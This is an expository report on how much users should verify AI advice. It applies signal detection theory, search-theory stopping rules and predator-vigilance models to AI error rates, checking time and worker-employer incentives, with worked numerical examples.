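# How much people should check AI advice, and how much they do

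## The choice a user faces when an AI gives advice

People consult AI systems about law, medicine, money and everyday office work, and some of the answers they get are wrong. A user can accept an answer, check it, or set it aside and do the work another way. Checking takes time, and much of that time is spent on answers that turn out to be right, so a user can check too much as well as too little. The right amount depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm a mistake would do, how good the user is at spotting one, and whether the advice serves someone else's interest. Most of the relevant theory is older than language models and comes from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects, the psychology of perception, and biologists' studies of how animals divide their time between feeding and watching for predators.

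*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who ask the same AI model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. The careful analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The quick analyst reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Lijo invented the pair, but the numbers are plausible. The quick analyst saves twenty-eight minutes but sends out two escaped errors, meaning errors that remain in the work after any checking and reach whoever uses it. If each took ten hours to fix later, saving those twenty-eight minutes would have led to twenty hours of extra work.

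Neither analyst knew beforehand that this draft had errors in it, so the errors alone don't show that the quick analyst was careless. If every figure had been right, the careful analyst would have spent extra time confirming them, and the quick one would have lost nothing. To judge either analyst fairly, we would have to look at how their checking habits work over many drafts, some with errors and some without.

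### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a user's belief about how likely the AI's advice is to be right and honestly given, while reliance is the act of following that advice. Experimenters can measure reliance from a record of decisions, but they have to ask people about their trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and explain why one is a poor substitute for the other. People may have to use a system they distrust, or they may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without ever having weighed its advice. The quick analyst's six minutes are evidence of reliance, but a high opinion of the model or a deadline could explain them equally well.

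People who trust an automated system more tend to rely on it more. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, set out the account that later researchers mostly start from, in which trust plays its largest role when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured trust and reliance separately in one experiment. Eighty students sorted faulty products from sound ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. The students rated their trust in the aid on a five-point scale, and Wiczorek and Meyer calculated reliance from how far the aid's cues changed the students' decisions. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more. But students also used an aid that was worse at the task than they were, and their confidence in their own judgement had no effect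 on how much they relied on the aid.

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. These are two of the four cells in the table. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse, which describe a person's whole way of using a machine. Over-reliance and under-reliance are narrower, since an experimenter can score them for each answer.

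| | The user accepts | The user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The user saves time | Under-reliance: the user redoes sound work |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: an error escapes | The error stays out of the work |

The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Rejecting a right answer wastes the time needed to produce it again, and the user usually loses that time immediately. The harm from accepting a wrong answer comes later, depends on what the error leads to, and, as Lijo points out, often falls on someone else.

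Checking has no column of its own because a user who compares a draft with its sources is gathering evidence before choosing a column. How long the user should check is a separate calculation that uses search theory. The simpler problem, which comes first, is what to do with an answer given the evidence the user already has.

### Base rates

Part of that evidence is the AI's error rate, q, which is the share of its outputs on a given kind of task that contain an error that matters. This is a base rate, a background frequency that doesn't depend on the particular answer. People make mistakes when they judge a case only by how it looks and ignore the base rate.

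Suppose a reader senses something off in 70% of an AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If the AI errs 10% of the time, then among 1,000 answers the reader will suspect 70 wrong ones and 270 right ones, so about one in five suspect answers is wrong. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time, then among 10,000 answers the reader will suspect 7 wrong ones and 2,997 right ones, so only about one in 430 suspect answers is wrong. The reader is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but errors in the second are so rare that nearly all the suspect answers are right ones that look odd.

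Users seldom know q, and measuring it takes a lot of work. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, write 140 briefs of the kind the two analysts wanted, and an automatic audit against the filings found no errors introduced by the model. This result is consistent with a model that never errs on such briefs, but also with an error rate of up to 2.1%, the upper limit Lijo calculates at 95% confidence. It also doesn't show how often the model errs on other tasks.

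### Suspicion as a signal

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding between two states of the world on uncertain evidence. It developed in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, to explain how people detect faint signals in background noise. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to the operators of automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, and modelled the person and the automatic alarm as one detection system. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who monitor AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness.

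When a user judges an AI's answer, the signal to detect is that the answer is wrong. Every answer leaves the user with some amount of suspicion, which might come from a margin that looks too high for the industry, a citation with no page number, or a total that conflicts with something half remembered. If this suspicion is expressed as a single number, wrong answers score higher on average. But some wrong answers read well and some right ones look strange, so the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one for right ones. In the overlap, the user cannot tell from suspicion alone whether the answer is right. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who looks at the sky to decide between the bicycle and the car, when some mornings look the same whether or not it is going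 to rain.

Two quantities describe the user: sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the person can tell wrong answers from right ones, regardless of any leaning toward accepting or rejecting them. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and suspicion doesn't help the user tell the two apart; at d′ = 3 the curves barely overlap. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the user flags an answer, meaning that the user declines to accept it as it stands. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, stress that a person can move the criterion more or less at will, while sensitivity depends on things such as the quality of the evidence and the person's skill and attention.

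A flagged wrong answer is a hit, and an accepted wrong answer is a miss. A flagged right answer is a false alarm. The remaining outcome, a right answer that the user accepts, has the unfortunate technical name "correct rejection", because the user has correctly rejected the idea that something is wrong. From the hit rate (the share of wrong answers flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers flagged), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, calculate both quantities with the standard formulas:

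d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.52. The uneasy reader, with 70% hits and 30% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.05 and a criterion c of 0, which means no lean either way. Wiczorek and Meyer gave the weaker of their two automated aids the same d′, and its advice was right 70% of the time when half the products were faulty. Their better aid had a d′ of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time.

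Lowering the criterion for flagging an answer catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Someone who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate but a d′ of zero, because they aren't distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For this reason Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well job candidates work with AI, argue against scoring candidates only on the errors they catch. They put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors and also score candidates on not flagging the true statements.

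### Where to set the threshold

The best criterion is to reject an answer whenever accepting it has a higher expected loss than rejecting it. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, given its appearance and the base rate of errors. The expected loss from accepting the answer is p times the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and the expected loss from rejecting it is (1 − p) times the loss from rejecting a correct one.

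Suppose that rejecting a correct answer wastes 10 minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes 600, the ten hours that Lijo allows for an error that is hard to undo. Rejecting then wastes less time on average whenever p, the probability that the answer is wrong, is above 10/610, or about 1.6%. The user should therefore reject even an answer that is 97% likely to be right.

To turn this into a rule about suspicion, the user needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more often wrong answers produce this much suspicion than right answers do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong equal the odds before reading it, q/(1 − q), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives the rule. Flag the answer when the likelihood ratio exceeds

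(1 − q)/q × (cost of a needless rejection)/(cost of an accepted error)

Peh and colleagues give a fuller version that also includes the benefits of the two right decisions. It makes little difference here, because a missed error takes up far more time than a needless check. If every flag leads to ten minutes of checking the filings, whether or not the figure is wrong, catching an error saves 590 minutes instead of 600, and the threshold at an error rate of 10% rises from 0.150 to 0.153.

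Now take a user with d′ = 1. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 9 × 10/600 = 0.15, so the user should flag an answer unless right answers look that way nearly seven times as often as wrong ones do. Maniscalco and colleagues show that the matching cutoff on the scale of suspicion lies ln(threshold)/d′ away from the midpoint between the two curves, which here puts it 1.9 standard deviations below the midpoint. With that cutoff, the user flags about 99% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 16.7 and the cutoff is 2.8 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the same user should flag about 1% of wrong answers.

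| Error rate q | Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Escaped errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 99% | 92% | 8 |
| 1% | 1.65 | 50% | 16% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 16.7 | 1% | 0.05% | 10 |

Counterintuitively, the last column shows that when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a user who responds in the best possible way lets through six times as many errors. The user does better overall because they no longer reject most of the sound answers. Accepting more answers lets more errors through, but the average loss per answer still falls from 8.8 minutes to 4.6.

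At a 10% error rate, the user gains very little by judging individual answers. A user who rejected everything unread would lose 9 minutes per answer, compared with 8.8 for the best use of suspicion and 60 for accepting everything. A user who kept the neutral criterion, where the two curves cross, would catch 69% of the errors but lose about 21 minutes per answer, more than twice as much as by rejecting everything. When the error rate and stakes are high and the user is mediocre at spotting errors, nearly all of the gain comes from having the right general level of suspicion, and judging individual answers saves only about 14 seconds more per answer.

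The best threshold also depends on the goal. Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a criterion is optimal only for a stated outcome, and the example supports this. A user who wanted to be right as often as possible, and treated both mistakes as equally bad, would use a threshold of 9 at an error rate of 10%. That user would catch about 4% of the errors, judge 90% of answers correctly, and lose 57 minutes per answer. An employer who rewards staff for the share of answers they judge correctly encourages them to use this threshold.

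The same arithmetic applies when the person who decides does not bear the whole loss. Suppose the quick analyst will personally lose only 30 of the 600 minutes, and the client or a colleague will lose the rest. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold that suits the analyst is then 3, and the analyst catches 27% of wrong answers, compared with 99% if the threshold reflected all 600 minutes. The analyst may have an accurate idea of q and be good at spotting errors, and still accept these wrong answers, though to an observer this looks like naive faith in the AI.

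At an error rate of 0.1%, the best policy accepts 99 of every 100 wrong answers. An experimenter who scored the user only on wrong answers would therefore record over-reliance almost every time, even though no other use of the same evidence would give better results on average. Peh and colleagues instead use the word for a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, which is a fault in the policy and can be present or absent whatever happens on a given answer. The answer-by-answer count is much easier to collect, but it cannot show that people rely too much without the error rate, the harm from each kind of mistake, and the number of right answers they rejected.

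### How good is a user's eye?

The model assumes that the two curves have the same spread, that the user knows q, and that every answer is either right or wrong. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, identify this division into right and wrong as a foundation of the standard theory. It fits a revenue figure better than a page of legal advice that is sound except for one overconfident paragraph. These simplifications are tolerable for working out which way a user should lean.

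The choice of d′ = 1 matters more, and it looks generous. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, in which people used AI advice to judge items such as skin lesions, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In the terms above, they rejected 66% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4. Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so they label hits and false alarms the other way round, but this does not affect d′.

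That figure comes from pooled averages, and sensitivity varied considerably between datasets. It covers only cases where the person already disagreed with the AI, so it leaves out wrong answers that matched the person's own mistake, which they would not have thought to question. These people were mostly judging by eye, without a document such as a company filing to consult.

As sensitivity falls, the best criterion moves towards the extremes. If d′ in the example is 0.4, the user should reject practically every answer at an error rate of 10% and accept practically every one at 0.1%. The error rate and the costs then settle the decision before the user reads the answer. The careful analyst avoided this by spending twenty-eight minutes checking the draft against the filings, which could expose a wrong figure, instead of relying on an impression of the draft.

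## The view that checking should follow error rates and stakes

The careful analyst spent an extra twenty-eight minutes comparing the draft with the filings and correcting it. Whether that was the right amount of time depends on what another minute of checking was likely to find. On the economic view, a user should stop checking when the expected benefit of another minute is less than the value of that minute, even though the draft may still contain an error. The user should therefore check for longer when the AI errs often or when a missed error would do a lot of harm.

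Lijo turned this view into a model with explicit formulas for how long to check and how much a user loses by misjudging the AI. Most of the mathematics comes from search theory.

### How quickly a search finds things

Search theory began in the Second World War, when the US Navy needed better ways to hunt submarines. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out much of it, and search and rescue services later adopted his results. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives a simple derivation of one of his main formulas. Suppose an aircraft flies a random path over a patch of sea and spots anything within a strip of fixed width. Let C be the area of the strip divided by the area of the patch, and cut the path into n short pieces. Each piece covers a share C/n of the patch, so it misses the target with probability 1 − C/n. The chance that all n pieces miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which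 approaches e^(−C) as n grows. The chance of finding the target is therefore 1 − e^(−C).

An aircraft that has swept an area equal to the whole patch has a 63% chance of finding the target, because it has flown over some places twice and over others not at all. If it sweeps the same area again, it has a 63% chance of finding a target it missed before, which brings its total chance to 86%.

Lijo applies the same law to a person looking for an error in a draft. If the draft contains an error and the user takes κ minutes on average to find it, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

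s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, the user finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

### When to stop checking

In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If the user finds the error, repairing it takes R minutes. If the user misses it, it costs c minutes later. The expected total for a user who checks for V minutes is

V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

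After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the user has not found is q × e^(−V/κ). In the next minute, the user has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding such an error, which would save c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

This is the same as saying that the remaining chance of an error must be greater than κ/(c − R). Lijo writes this quantity as q† ("q dagger"). It is the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves. Setting the remaining chance of an error equal to q† and solving for V gives the best checking time:

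V* = κ × ln(q/q†)

If q is already below q†, the best checking time is zero.

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to undo if the user misses it. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs on 10% of drafts, the user should check for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The careful analyst spent 28 minutes, including repairs to two figures. At 10 minutes per repair, that leaves 8 minutes of checking, about 4 minutes less than the formula gives for a 10% error rate.

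### Why a better AI makes the work faster but not cleaner

The user stops checking when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to q†. So as long as the initial chance, q, is above q†, the share of drafts that go out with an error is q†. With the costs above, that share is 0.85%, whether the AI errs on half of the drafts or on one in a hundred.

A better AI saves time, because each tenfold fall in q cuts the best checking time by κ × ln 10 minutes, or about 11.5 minutes here. When q falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but 85 of every 10,000 drafts still contain an error that the user missed. The finished work has fewer errors only when q falls below 0.85%. The user then stops checking, so every AI error escapes, but the AI makes fewer errors than the user used to miss.

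If the stakes are high enough to put q† below 0.1%, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% saves the same number of minutes as raising it from 99% to 99.9%. This pattern is hard to see from accuracy scores because the first step looks much bigger.

Making errors easier to find lowers q† itself. If the AI linked every figure to its source and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would fall to 0.42%. With an AI that errs on 10% of drafts, the user would check for about 8 minutes instead of 12 and let through half as many errors. With an AI that errs on 1.5%, the best checking time would rise slightly, from 2.9 minutes to 3.2, because each minute of checking would catch enough extra errors to justify checking longer, but the total loss would still fall.

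The idea that a searcher should bring the remaining risk down to a fixed level comes from Koopman (1957), who studied how to divide limited effort among several places. His solution is to search only where the target is likely enough to be, so that every place searched ends with the same remaining chance of containing it. Suppose one half of a report has an 8% chance of containing an error, the other half has a 2% chance, and an error in either takes five minutes to find on average. The user should spend the first seven minutes on the riskier half, which brings its remaining risk down to 2%, and then divide any further time equally between the halves.

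Checking also limits how much time even a perfect AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft of it. Lijo points out that if people review every output for that long, the work can go at most 3.7 times faster, even when the AI writes its drafts instantly and makes no mistakes. To go faster, people would have to review more quickly or stop reviewing some drafts.

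### What it costs to misjudge the AI

So far the user has known q. Now suppose that the user thinks the AI errs m times less often than it does. This user stops checking κ × ln(m) minutes too early, when the remaining chance of an error is m × q† instead of q†. The extra escaped errors per draft are (m − 1) × q†, and each costs c − R minutes more than if the user had found it. Since q† × (c − R) = κ, the extra errors cost κ × (m − 1) minutes. Subtracting the checking time saved gives the net loss:

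κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

A user who underestimates the error rate tenfold therefore loses 6.7κ per draft. In the example, this user thinks an AI with a 10% error rate errs on only 1% of drafts. The user saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, and the extra errors lose an average of 45 minutes per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes. Anyone who times only the work itself would see this user as more productive than one who checks properly.

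The same formula applies to users who overestimate the error rate, for whom m is below 1. At m = 0.1, the loss is 1.4κ, or 7 minutes. This user spends 11.5 minutes too long checking but recovers some of that time by catching more errors. Lijo concludes that people who must misjudge an AI should trust it too little rather than too much.

The 6.7κ figure holds only when q is more than ten times q†, which is high enough that even the over-trusting user does some checking. When q is between q† and ten times q†, the over-trusting user doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller, at κ × (q/q† − 1 − ln(q/q†)). The 1.4κ figure holds whenever q is above q†. The table gives the results for κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600.

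| True error rate q | Best checking time (minutes) | Loss if the user thinks q is ten times lower (minutes) | Loss if the user thinks q is ten times higher (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 33.5 | 7.0 |

So Lijo's advice depends on the error rate. Above about 3%, tenfold over-trust is worse than tenfold distrust, and the gap soon becomes large as the rate rises. Below about 3%, distrust is worse, because the over-trusting user misses only a few errors while the distrustful one spends 15 minutes checking drafts that are nearly always right. As AI systems improve on a given task, checking too much becomes a worse mistake than checking too little, unless the stakes rise as well.

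The advice also assumes that distrustful users will check the AI's work for longer, but some will do the work by hand instead. Suppose a user wrongly believes that the AI with a 10% error rate errs on every draft. This user expects to lose about 39 minutes per draft to checking, repairs and later problems, when the right amount of checking would bring the expected loss to about 18 minutes. If the job takes 35 minutes by hand, the user will choose that and lose about 17 minutes more than necessary, even if the handmade version has no errors. That is more than twice the 7-minute loss in the table.

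### When the worker and the employer want different things

The decision whether to use the AI at all is part of the model that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) present in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result, where 1 is the most effort possible. The worker succeeds at the task with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Checking detects an AI error with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task. The overall chance of success is

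(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

The worker weighs success and failure against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task. The worker makes both choices, although the employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

For any given level of checking, a worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as they delegate more, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. This leaves three options: manual work, delegation with checking, and delegation without checking. The best one depends on how much effort the task takes by hand and how good the worker is at spotting AI errors.

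Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, and the employer counts 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. Delegating blindly lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker still gains 1.1 units overall by delegating. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gains only 0.75 from the effort saved.

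Checking could repair some of this damage, but the worker may have no reason to do it. A worker who would catch 23% of the AI's errors at full effort gets at most 0.84 units of benefit per unit of effort from the first bit of checking, so the worker doesn't check. For the employer, the same unit of effort brings about 2 units of benefit and costs 0.3, so the employer would want the worker to check as thoroughly as possible. Both know exactly how often the AI errs, but they want different amounts of checking because the worker has less to lose from the errors.

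If the quick analyst again bears only 30 of the 600 minutes, Lijo's formula gives a personal break-even rate of 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst has no reason to check, but the people who together bear the whole loss would want 12 minutes of checking.

Because workers delegate everything or nothing, a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose doing the task by hand takes only 1 unit of effort. A worker who would catch just under 41% of the AI's errors at full effort does every task by hand. With slightly better checking skills, the same worker delegates every task, checks at three-quarters of full effort and catches about 35% of the errors. The improvement in skill therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 74% and leaves the employer slightly worse off.

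A better AI can lead to more failures. Suppose a worker cannot spot AI errors at all and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, blind delegation takes 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, blind delegation takes only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates everything and the success rate falls to 70%. In Lijo's model, by contrast, a better AI leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged over a wide range.

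Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the switches easy to see, so the example shows that such losses are possible, not that they are common. The switches are sudden partly because the payoff is a straight line. When the researchers add a small penalty that grows with the square of d, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes gradual. The conflict with the employer remains, as it does when tasks vary in difficulty or workers misjudge the AI. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate blindly more often, while those who underestimate it do more by hand, which avoids some of the harm but gives up some of the benefit.

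### Which results survive without the assumptions

Lijo's exact formulas depend on the exponential law, which describes a search along a random path. An orderly search does better. The U.S. Coast Guard calculates that an aircraft flying evenly spaced parallel tracks, with a sensor that detects everything in its strip, is certain to find the target once it has swept an area equal to the patch. A random search of the same length succeeds 63% of the time. If the sensor detects only half of what it passes but covers a strip twice as wide, parallel tracks succeed 75% of the time. Fatigue, distraction and navigation errors bring the success rates of real searches closer to that of a random search.

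A reader who compares a brief with its sources line by line is closer to the aircraft on parallel tracks. Suppose a complete comparison takes 20 minutes and catches any error. Every minute is equally useful, so the user should check everything if the error rate is above the break-even rate of 20/590, or 3.4%, and nothing if it is below. If the AI's error rate falls from 4% to 3%, a user who responds optimally stops checking, and escaped errors rise from none to 3%. The AI reviewers in Lijo's own experiment behaved much like this, checking either every line or none.

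The search theorist De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, described the exponential law as fairly realistic for many military uses but unsuitable for some others, and showed how to plan a search with any detection curve. Lijo tried curves on which detection starts faster or slower than the exponential law allows. With these curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of q, and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved.

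One reason for such curves is that some errors are much easier to find than others. A 1983 letter on the *hazards of optimal proofreading* criticised an earlier model in which a reader was equally likely to spot every misprint, and suggested counting each type of error separately. Suppose half of an AI's errors take 2 minutes to find on average and the other half take 20. At an error rate of 10%, and with the same costs as before, the best checking time is about 10 minutes, and about 3.1% of drafts go out with an error, nearly always a hard one to find. If the AI's error rate falls to 5%, about 2.0% of drafts go out with an error, so in this case a better AI does reduce the errors that get through.

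Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a user who thinks errors are rarer never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through, because a lower believed error rate reduces the expected benefit of every minute of checking. In 11 of 12 comparisons with other curves, over-trust made the work both faster and worse, and in the other it changed nothing. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than figures such as 6.7κ.

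The model also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. *Stopping rules for proofreading*, an older paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, deals with manuscripts with an unknown number of misprints. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with a known average (the usual pattern for independent rare events), the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance. In that case, finding many misprints doesn't suggest that many remain.

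Readers often don't know the average number of errors, but the errors they find help to estimate it. Software testers face the same problem when they decide whether a program is ready to release. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule by Dalal and Mallows (1988) under which testers continue for longer when they have found more bugs. They stop when the estimated average number of bugs left falls to the cost of testing per minute, times the average time to find a bug, divided by the saving from finding one. When the cost and saving are measured in minutes, this threshold is Lijo's q†. With the costs in the example, someone would check for 24 minutes if they had found one error and 27 if they had found two. But someone who had found none would stop immediately, so the rule suits large programs with many bugs better than one-page briefs.

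Lijo also assumes that users decide in advance how long to check and keep going even after finding an error. If there is only one error to find, it makes more sense to stop as soon as it turns up. A user who does this continues only while the draft still looks clean, and gives up when the chance that this draft contains an error has fallen to q†. At an error rate of 10%, that takes almost 13 minutes. The share of drafts with an escaped error is then

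q† × (1 − q)/(1 − q†)

This comes to 0.60% when the AI errs on 30% of drafts, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. A better AI therefore leads to slightly more escaped errors, though the differences are small enough that Lijo's original conclusion is nearly right.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Pollock (1964), in *Sequential Search and Detection*, criticized the search theory of the time for assuming that searchers never mistake noise for a target. In Pollock's version, the searcher decides after each observation whether to declare the target present, declare it absent or look again, and each kind of wrong answer carries a penalty. Lijo notes that false alarms add working time and change the exact formulas, but over-trust still leads to less checking and more escaped errors.

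### How much error rates vary

All these calculations need a value for q, which two people can estimate by checking the same material independently. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses George Pólya's method for doing this. If one reader finds a errors, another finds b, and both find c of the same errors, the total is roughly ab/c. Suppose the readers find 6 and 5 errors in a batch of drafts, with 3 in common. The second reader found 3 of the first reader's 6, which suggests that the second reader catches about half of all errors, so the batch contains about 10. Together the readers found 8, so about 2 remain. The estimate is too low if both readers notice the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones.

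Two figures published in 2026 show how far q can vary between tasks. All 140 briefs in Lijo's test were clean, which put the upper limit on q at 2.1%. Huang and colleagues used an existing set of chest X-ray diagnoses in which an AI and a clinician each judged whether 14 conditions were present. In the 38 cases they examined, the AI agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions 37% of the time, an error rate of 63%. The data predate the analysis, so this figure does not describe the best imaging systems of 2026.

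Much of the difference comes from how errors are counted. An AI that was right about each condition 93% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 14 right in about 36% of cases. Its error rate would be 7% per condition but about 64% per case. The right unit is whatever the user accepts or rejects as a whole. For a diagnosis, that is probably somewhere between a single condition and the full case, since not every wrong label changes the treatment.

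The clinician in this example got all 14 conditions right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, and took about a third less time with the AI. Both models predict that someone who checks too little will work faster and less accurately, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

With the costs used throughout this report, an error rate of 63% calls for about 22 minutes of checking, and a rate of 2.1% for about four and a half minutes. The briefs may need no checking at all, but 140 clean briefs are too few to establish that their error rate, q, is below 0.85%. That would take about 350 clean briefs.

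## The view that users should be wary in the way prey animals are

The calculations so far deal with one draft at a time. People who use AI at work get answers all day, and checking one leaves less time for everything else. Prey animals have a similar problem. A deer can't easily graze and watch for predators at the same time. Biologists call the time an animal spends watching for predators instead of feeding "vigilance", and they have worked out how much of it an animal needs. Applied to AI, their results suggest that users should always stay somewhat wary, become warier when something looks wrong, and accept many false alarms if missing an error would be disastrous.

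### Feeding and watching

Brown, Laundré and Gurung (1999), in *The Ecology of Fear*, modelled mountain lions hunting mule deer in southern Idaho. In their model, the risk that a lion kills a deer in a given period is

m/(k + bu)

Here m is how often the deer encounters a lion, and u is the share of its time it spends watching, from 0 to 1. A deer that never watches has a risk of m/k, so 1/k measures how lethal lions are to an unwary deer. The term b measures how much watching helps.

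Let F be the value of a whole period of feeding and L the loss if a lion catches the deer. A deer that watches for a share u of its time gains F(1 − u) from feeding and loses L × m/(k + bu) on average to lions. Each small increase in u loses food at the rate F and reduces the expected loss to lions at the rate Lmb/(k + bu)². The deer does best when these two rates are equal, which happens when (k + bu)² = mbL/F. Solving for u gives

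u* = √(mL/(bF)) − k/b

The deer should not watch at all if this comes out below 0, and should watch all the time if it comes out above 1.

Suppose k = 1, b = 4 and L/F = 10, so a deer that gets caught loses as much as it gains from ten periods of feeding. A real deer would lose far more by dying, but these values keep the arithmetic simple.

| Encounters per period (m) | Best share of time spent watching (u*) | Share of encounters that end in capture | Captures per period |
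|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 25% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.025 | 0% | 100% | 0.025 |

As lions become rarer, deer become less wary, so each lion that turns up is more likely to catch one, although the deer are still safer overall. Brown and colleagues expect prey to become "sheep-like in their wariness" when predators are very rare, which makes them easy to hunt.

Each term has a rough counterpart in checking AI.

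| Term | For the deer | For the user |
|---|---|---|
| m | How often it encounters a lion | How often the AI makes an error that matters |
| 1/k | How lethal a lion is to an unwary deer | How likely an unchecked error is to do harm |
| b | How much watching helps | How well checking exposes errors |
| u | Share of time spent watching | Share of working time spent checking |
| L | The loss if a lion catches it | The cost of an escaped error |
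| F | The value of feeding | The value of the work the user could do instead |

This is only an analogy, and the behaviour of deer is not evidence about what people do or should do with AI. A deer that looks up can spot any predator nearby, while a user who checks an answer learns about that answer and perhaps a little about the next one. A lion kills the deer it catches, but a user who misses an error usually goes on working. Lions also respond to how watchful the deer is, whereas ordinary factual mistakes don't depend on how watchful the user is.

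The deer model also differs from Lijo's search model in what happens when the danger falls. In Lijo's model, a better AI leaves the share of drafts with an escaped error unchanged over a wide range. In the deer model, every fourfold fall in encounters halves captures, as the table above shows. The results differ because Lijo's exponential law treats all errors as equally easy to find. If the ease of finding them instead follows an exponential distribution, the share still undiscovered after V minutes is 1/(1 + V/κ), which has the same form as the deer's risk. With κ = 5, 25% of errors remain undiscovered after 15 minutes, compared with 5% under Lijo's law. The deer model may therefore be the better guide to an AI that makes both obvious slips and subtle mistakes.

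### When watching works better

Brown and colleagues show that an animal should watch more as watching becomes more effective, but only up to a point. With m = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, the best share of time to spend watching rises from zero at b = 1 to a peak of 25% at b = 4, then falls to 9% at b = 100. The deer might as well eat when watching hardly helps, and a few glances are enough when it works extremely well. Captures fall throughout, from 0.1 per period at b = 1 to 0.01 at b = 100.

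In Lijo's formula, the best checking time also rises and then falls as errors take longer to find. With an error rate of 10% and the costs used earlier, it is about four minutes when an error takes one minute to find, and it peaks at about 22 minutes when an error takes about 22 minutes to find. If an error takes 59 minutes to find, the user should not check at all.

The time a person spends checking is therefore a poor measure of how careful they are. Someone may check for only two minutes because their AI links each figure to the right line of the filing, or because they have no practical way to check the answer and have sensibly given up. An employer who sees only the two minutes can't tell these cases apart, although far more errors go unnoticed in the second.

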